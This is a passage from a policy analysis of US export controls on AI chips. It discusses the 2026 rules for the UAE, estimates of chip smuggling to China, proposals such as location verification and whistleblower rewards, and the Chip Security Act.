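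The July strategy assumed that electricity was the main limit on American data centers, which made building abroad attractive. In a 2026 CNAS analysis, Egan and two colleagues described chip production as a binding constraint too. If American companies cannot get enough chips, every chip sold to G42 is one they cannot install at home, and the case for generous exports is weaker than it was in 2025.

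### The draft licensing rule of March 2026

The draft that Commerce had sent to the White House in February showed one way to quantify Egan's division. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), companies would have needed American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, with stricter conditions for larger purchases.

According to Reuters' account, relayed by the market research firm TrendForce, even sales of under 1,000 chips could have required a license. A sale would have qualified for an exemption only if the chipmaker monitored the chips after export and the buyer ran software that prevented them from being linked into large clusters. Buyers seeking up to 100,000 chips might have needed assurances from their governments, and American officials could have inspected installations approaching 200,000 chips. Tom's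 Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* adds that purchases of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips would in effect have required the buyer to invest in American AI infrastructure.

The draft was closer to Egan's plan than the AI Diffusion Rule had been, because it gave more weight to the size of a cluster than to the buyer's nationality. The anti-clustering software would also have given "subfrontier" a technical meaning. But the draft was stricter than the rule toward allies. An Australian company could have bought 1,500 GB300s under the rule after signing a certification, but under the draft it would have needed authorization before the seller could get a license. Egan had wanted to reduce this kind of friction.

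Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13. A US official told Reuters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft". The withdrawal left the government without a general policy on how much computing power a partner country could have, and it continued to decide country by country.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

For a year after the Gulf deals, the older controls still required a license for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and officials granted few. In November 2025 Commerce authorized 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). A data center of that size is 2 percent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. The authorization came with security and reporting requirements, and only a first batch had reached G42 by July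 2026. In practice, the government was exporting modest quantities under supervision, much as Egan had recommended.

BIS changed course in a rule that took effect on July 10 and was published four days later. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moves the country into Country Group A:5, the export category of close American allies, and allows license exceptions for some military items, satellites and industrial technology. Emirati government agencies can now receive AI chips without a license, as can G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. All other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned companies not on the list, still need a license or approval by name. BIS also said it would look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed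 investment firm.

BIS justified the upgrade mainly by pointing to the military partnership. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, an American operation against Iran, and the country's commitment to preventing diversion. The Emiratis also reaffirmed their promise to match their domestic investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. According to the Federal Register, BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. The administration could add that most of the approved chip buyers are American companies, which Washington can supervise more easily than foreign ones.

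Critics thought the United States had received too little in return. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. It warned that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the conditions on earlier shipments, and that those conditions had limited Chinese customers' remote access. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. This makes a concession with few visible conditions harder to defend, though it does not prove that the payment influenced the rule.

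*US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, disputes reports that controlled goods had simply become license-free for the UAE, since recipients must be approved by name. This correction is fair for the country as a whole, but it matters less for AI chips, because the approved list includes G42, the buyer that had worried US officials most, and the rule doesn't limit how many chips G42 can buy.

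The UAE rule does not meet the terms Egan had proposed a year earlier. She had wanted computing power to spread only with security standards attached, and the license was the way to attach them. The UAE rule also lacks any safeguard against the UAE overtaking the United States. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies partly closed the gap on remote access. Such controls also apply to G42, because approval under the UAE rule does not override them.

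The danger of the Gulf overtaking the United States also looked smaller by then, for reasons unrelated to export policy. Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. A Just Security article cites a model that two of its authors built. In the model, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and two years in the United States. With a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, returns in the UAE fell below those in the United States. The attacks support Egan's preference for putting the most sensitive sites in places like Australia, which she had recommended partly for its safety from physical threats.

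Of Egan's other proposed partners, Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's new status, though Just Security expected it to ask for the same. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule requires licenses for chip exports to Brazil, among other countries. BIS could use those licenses to impose the controls on Chinese access that Egan wanted in Brazil, though she had hoped to negotiate them as part of a wider agreement.

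The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American owners, which would give Washington more oversight of it. If the two companies have not become American by that date, they must apply to stay on the list. The commerce secretary will have 30 days to decide on their applications, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Commerce could use that decision to restore the security conditions it dropped in July.

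## Proposals against chip smuggling

Negotiated terms bind only buyers who disclose their identity. A Chinese company that buys through a front company abroad never asks Washington for a license, and its chips don't count toward any cap. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated how many chips were reaching China this way and made six recommendations for stopping the smuggling. The working paper appeared in June 2025, a month after the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Erich Grunewald is a researcher at IAPS, and Tim Fist, an engineer who used to work on AI chips and software, is an adjunct fellow at CNAS.

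The analysts' median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In an October 2023 CNAS paper, they had given even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, about one-eleventh of the new median.

### From reported cases to an estimate

Grunewald and Fist started from press reports and advertisements. Six news outlets had described large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Grunewald and Fist also found 57 listings for servers containing banned chips and 75 for single cards on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If all the listings matched those averages, they would offer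 nearly 100,000 chips in total, but the two expected some listings to be fake.

They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and records the spread of the results. In the main scenario, between 38 and 150 vendors in China each sell between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Seventy-five vendors each selling 130 chips a month, roughly the geometric means of those ranges, would sell 117,000 a year. In a second scenario, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 percent of them to China. The authors gave a 75 percent chance to the first scenario alone, 20 percent to both together and 5 percent to the framework being wrong.

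The range for the number of vendors has reasonable support, since *Wall Street Journal* reporters had counted about 70 and contacted 25. The sales per vendor are much less certain and matter more. Press reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which Grunewald and Fist used as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 vendors would sell 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the median estimate of 140,000. They had a reason for going higher, because reporters had documented single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and the biggest smugglers may avoid reporters altogether, but most of the median estimate still comes from this assumption about unseen sales.

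The CNAS analysts acknowledged that they had modeled how smuggling might succeed more than how it might fail. But they also wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, although their simulation showed only that this was more likely than not.

If the estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For running finished models, the median was 6 percent. Most of the rest came from Huawei's chips and from about a million H20s that Nvidia had sold legally. The smuggled share was lower for running models because the H20 is relatively good at that task. The authors expected smuggling's share to grow because the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025.

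### Epoch AI's higher estimate

A new estimate from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's AI computing power (*Diversion and resale*, April 2026). The table gives medians, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

| | Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 and 2025 |
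|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

The two estimates for 2024 are close but not independent. Epoch made one calculation from the number of sellers in China and their sales, using Grunewald and Fist's method and much of their data. Its other calculation is a better check because it starts from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Those allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, but allowed for 10 to 80 percent. It based the rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

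Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing 50,000 may or may not be in China.

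Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on vendor counts or detection rates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. By late 2026, the evidence of large-scale smuggling was much better than what Grunewald and Fist had in June 2025, though the top of Epoch's range is still more than five times the bottom.

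### The six recommendations

Grunewald and Fist blamed weak enforcement partly on the law. An exporter commits a crime only by violating the controls willfully, so a company is safest if it knows little about where its chips end up. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but it has reportedly been reluctant to. It had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it spent $55 million on enforcement for all controlled goods in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases.

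Their first recommendation was that companies check their buyers more carefully. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, so it could require server makers and distributors to check their buyers too, and stop supplying those that refuse. The companies would share their plans with BIS, which would verify that they followed them. This would need no new law or money, but the authors noted that most smuggling probably happens after a distributor has sold the chips, when Nvidia has the least information about them.

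The second proposal was a duty to notify BIS when chips change hands or move abroad. The authors drafted the regulation, modeling it on an existing rule for thermal cameras. It would apply to anyone who transfers more than 100 controlled chips over three months. A Taiwanese distributor that sold 150 H100s to an Indonesian company in March would have until the end of April to send BIS the serial numbers and the buyer's name and address. Smugglers would not report honestly, but BIS could use the last honest seller's report to work out whom to question. The threshold is probably too high, because the smallest vendors in the authors' simulation, at 17 chips a month, would never reach it.

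The third recommendation was location verification, and the fourth was to bring in the intelligence agencies. These agencies have long experience with smuggling networks and can work inside China, where Chinese law and a U.S.-China agreement limit BIS's investigations. Under the proposal, the director of national intelligence would make export enforcement a top priority and set up a joint team of analysts with the Commerce Department. The team would map smuggling networks, warn of imminent shipments and pass leads to companies.

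Fifth, they asked Congress to reward whistleblowers with 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. An insider whose report led to a $200 million fine would receive $20 million to $60 million. Foreigners could also apply, since most violations happen abroad. They also wanted to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Senators from both parties had introduced a whistleblower bill in April 2025.

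Finally, the analysts urged Congress to grant the White House's request for $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million. They calculated that fines on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase. As precedent, they cited the $300 million penalty that BIS imposed in 2023 on Seagate, a hard drive maker, for selling to Huawei. But Seagate had assets that BIS could reach, while a front company in Southeast Asia may have none by the time BIS finds it. Whistleblower rewards have the same weakness because they also come out of penalties. Both measures would work best against suppliers such as server makers.

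### How location verification works

Location verification relies on the time signals take to travel. Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, owns 1,000 H100s, and Nvidia runs a trusted server across the strait in Singapore. To check one chip, the server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took to arrive.

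Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has traveled at most 200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometers of Singapore. Hainan, an island in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer.

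A fast reply therefore proves that the chip was near the server at that moment, but a slow reply is inconclusive because the network may have been congested. Chip designers would need servers close to their customers, above all near China, since Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 kilometers from the border. Grunewald and Fist proposed that designers add the feature through a firmware update and have buyers verify their chips within a month of shipment and regularly after that. If a large batch stopped replying, the designer would investigate and tell BIS. BIS would then know from the notification records who had last owned the missing chips.

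In location verification, a missing reply can mean that a chip is in China, broken or offline, and a smuggled chip would keep working. The check also does not show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented the 1,000 chips in Johor, they would still pass. Addressing remote access would require the know-your-customer checks that CNAS analysts had proposed separately.

The authors suggested that BIS use the ordinary licensing process to make periodic verification a condition of importing chips. In June 2025, that condition would not have covered shipments to Malaysia or Singapore, because sellers needed no license to ship there. The know-your-customer condition in the April comment had the same gap.

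The notification duty was a pared-down version of an earlier proposal by Fist and Grunewald. In January 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, on enforcing rules through security features built into chips. Location verification requires much less than the features in that report, since software can add it to chips already on sale. In July 2025, Egan called for defense-funded research on more ambitious features.

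### Security, privacy and trust

In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit any remote control built into a chip, and that such controls would damage trust in American technology. Grunewald and Fist's design largely avoids this objection because it gives neither Nvidia nor BIS a way to read a customer's data or turn off a chip. It does less to address the risk of ordinary software bugs, because the update would put the same new network-accessible code on nearly every advanced chip outside the United States, and attackers would look for flaws in it.

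Privacy is a smaller problem than it first appears. According to Grunewald and Fist, the owner decides whether and when to run a check, and the result shows only the chip's approximate location. If BIS made the checks a license condition, the owner would have little choice, but BIS would still learn less than from the proposed notification duty, which requires exact addresses and therefore raises a greater privacy concern.

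The hardest objection to answer is that buyers may not want chips that report to an American company and may choose a Chinese supplier instead. As with the caps, that risk depends on how many chips China can export. A buyer in Malaysia might accept the check if it led to a license that BIS would otherwise refuse. Still, the government should keep the check as limited as Grunewald and Fist proposed.

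The industry also questions whether the technology works. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors a bill that would require tracking, says Nvidia told him privately that tracking is feasible but put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The physics is simple and networks already measure delays routinely, so the remaining doubts are about running the system reliably for hundreds of thousands of chips.

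Nvidia has also developed monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. Honest data center operators might find it useful, but installation is optional, so smugglers would not install it.

### The Senate hearing of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also insisted Nvidia had complied with the controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026). Senators from both parties questioned him about Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives.

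Chris McGuire, a China specialist, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang could not or would not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. When Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, the company had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

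Better due diligence should have caught a buyer like Megaspeed. Under a notification requirement, BIS would have learned of the later sales by other companies, which Nvidia's own list did not stop. Location verification could have narrowed down what happened to the 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find. But it would not have settled McGuire's other question, whether Megaspeed was a Chinese company in disguise, because such a company could use its chips in Malaysia without moving them.

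McGuire called the affair at minimum "a massive compliance failure" and thought it showed the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. That counts against relying on the first recommendation alone, under which Nvidia would investigate its own customers. The government's role is also in question. Huang says Nvidia did not know about the diversion, and a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what the department had told Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

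### The Chip Security Act

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included two of the six ideas. It recommended exploring location verification and having Commerce work with intelligence officials on chip enforcement. Members of Congress from both parties had proposed going further in May 2025 with the Chip Security Act, which would have required location verification on restricted chips within six months and required exporters to tell BIS when a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern.

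The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes software but also "periodic on-site audits". Commerce would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year to require it. Rehman, who writes as a non-expert, objects that a company expecting an inspection can prepare for it. Grunewald and Fist had made much the same point about exporters' existing inspections, and it was one of their reasons for proposing location verification. The act was written to require location verification, but under the committee's version Commerce could choose audits alone.

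In November 2026, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for the annual defense bill. On the day of Huang's testimony, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export control bills to it, apparently the same three. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. If the defense bill passes in December with the committee's one-year deadline, companies might not have to secure their chips until the end of 2027.

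Commerce could act sooner. Its November 2026 rule requires licenses for exports to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, so BIS can now make location verification a condition of those exports. The condition would not apply to American companies there that use the exemption for monthly reporting. It also would not cover sales inside the United States, even those to Chinese-owned firms, as McGuire points out.
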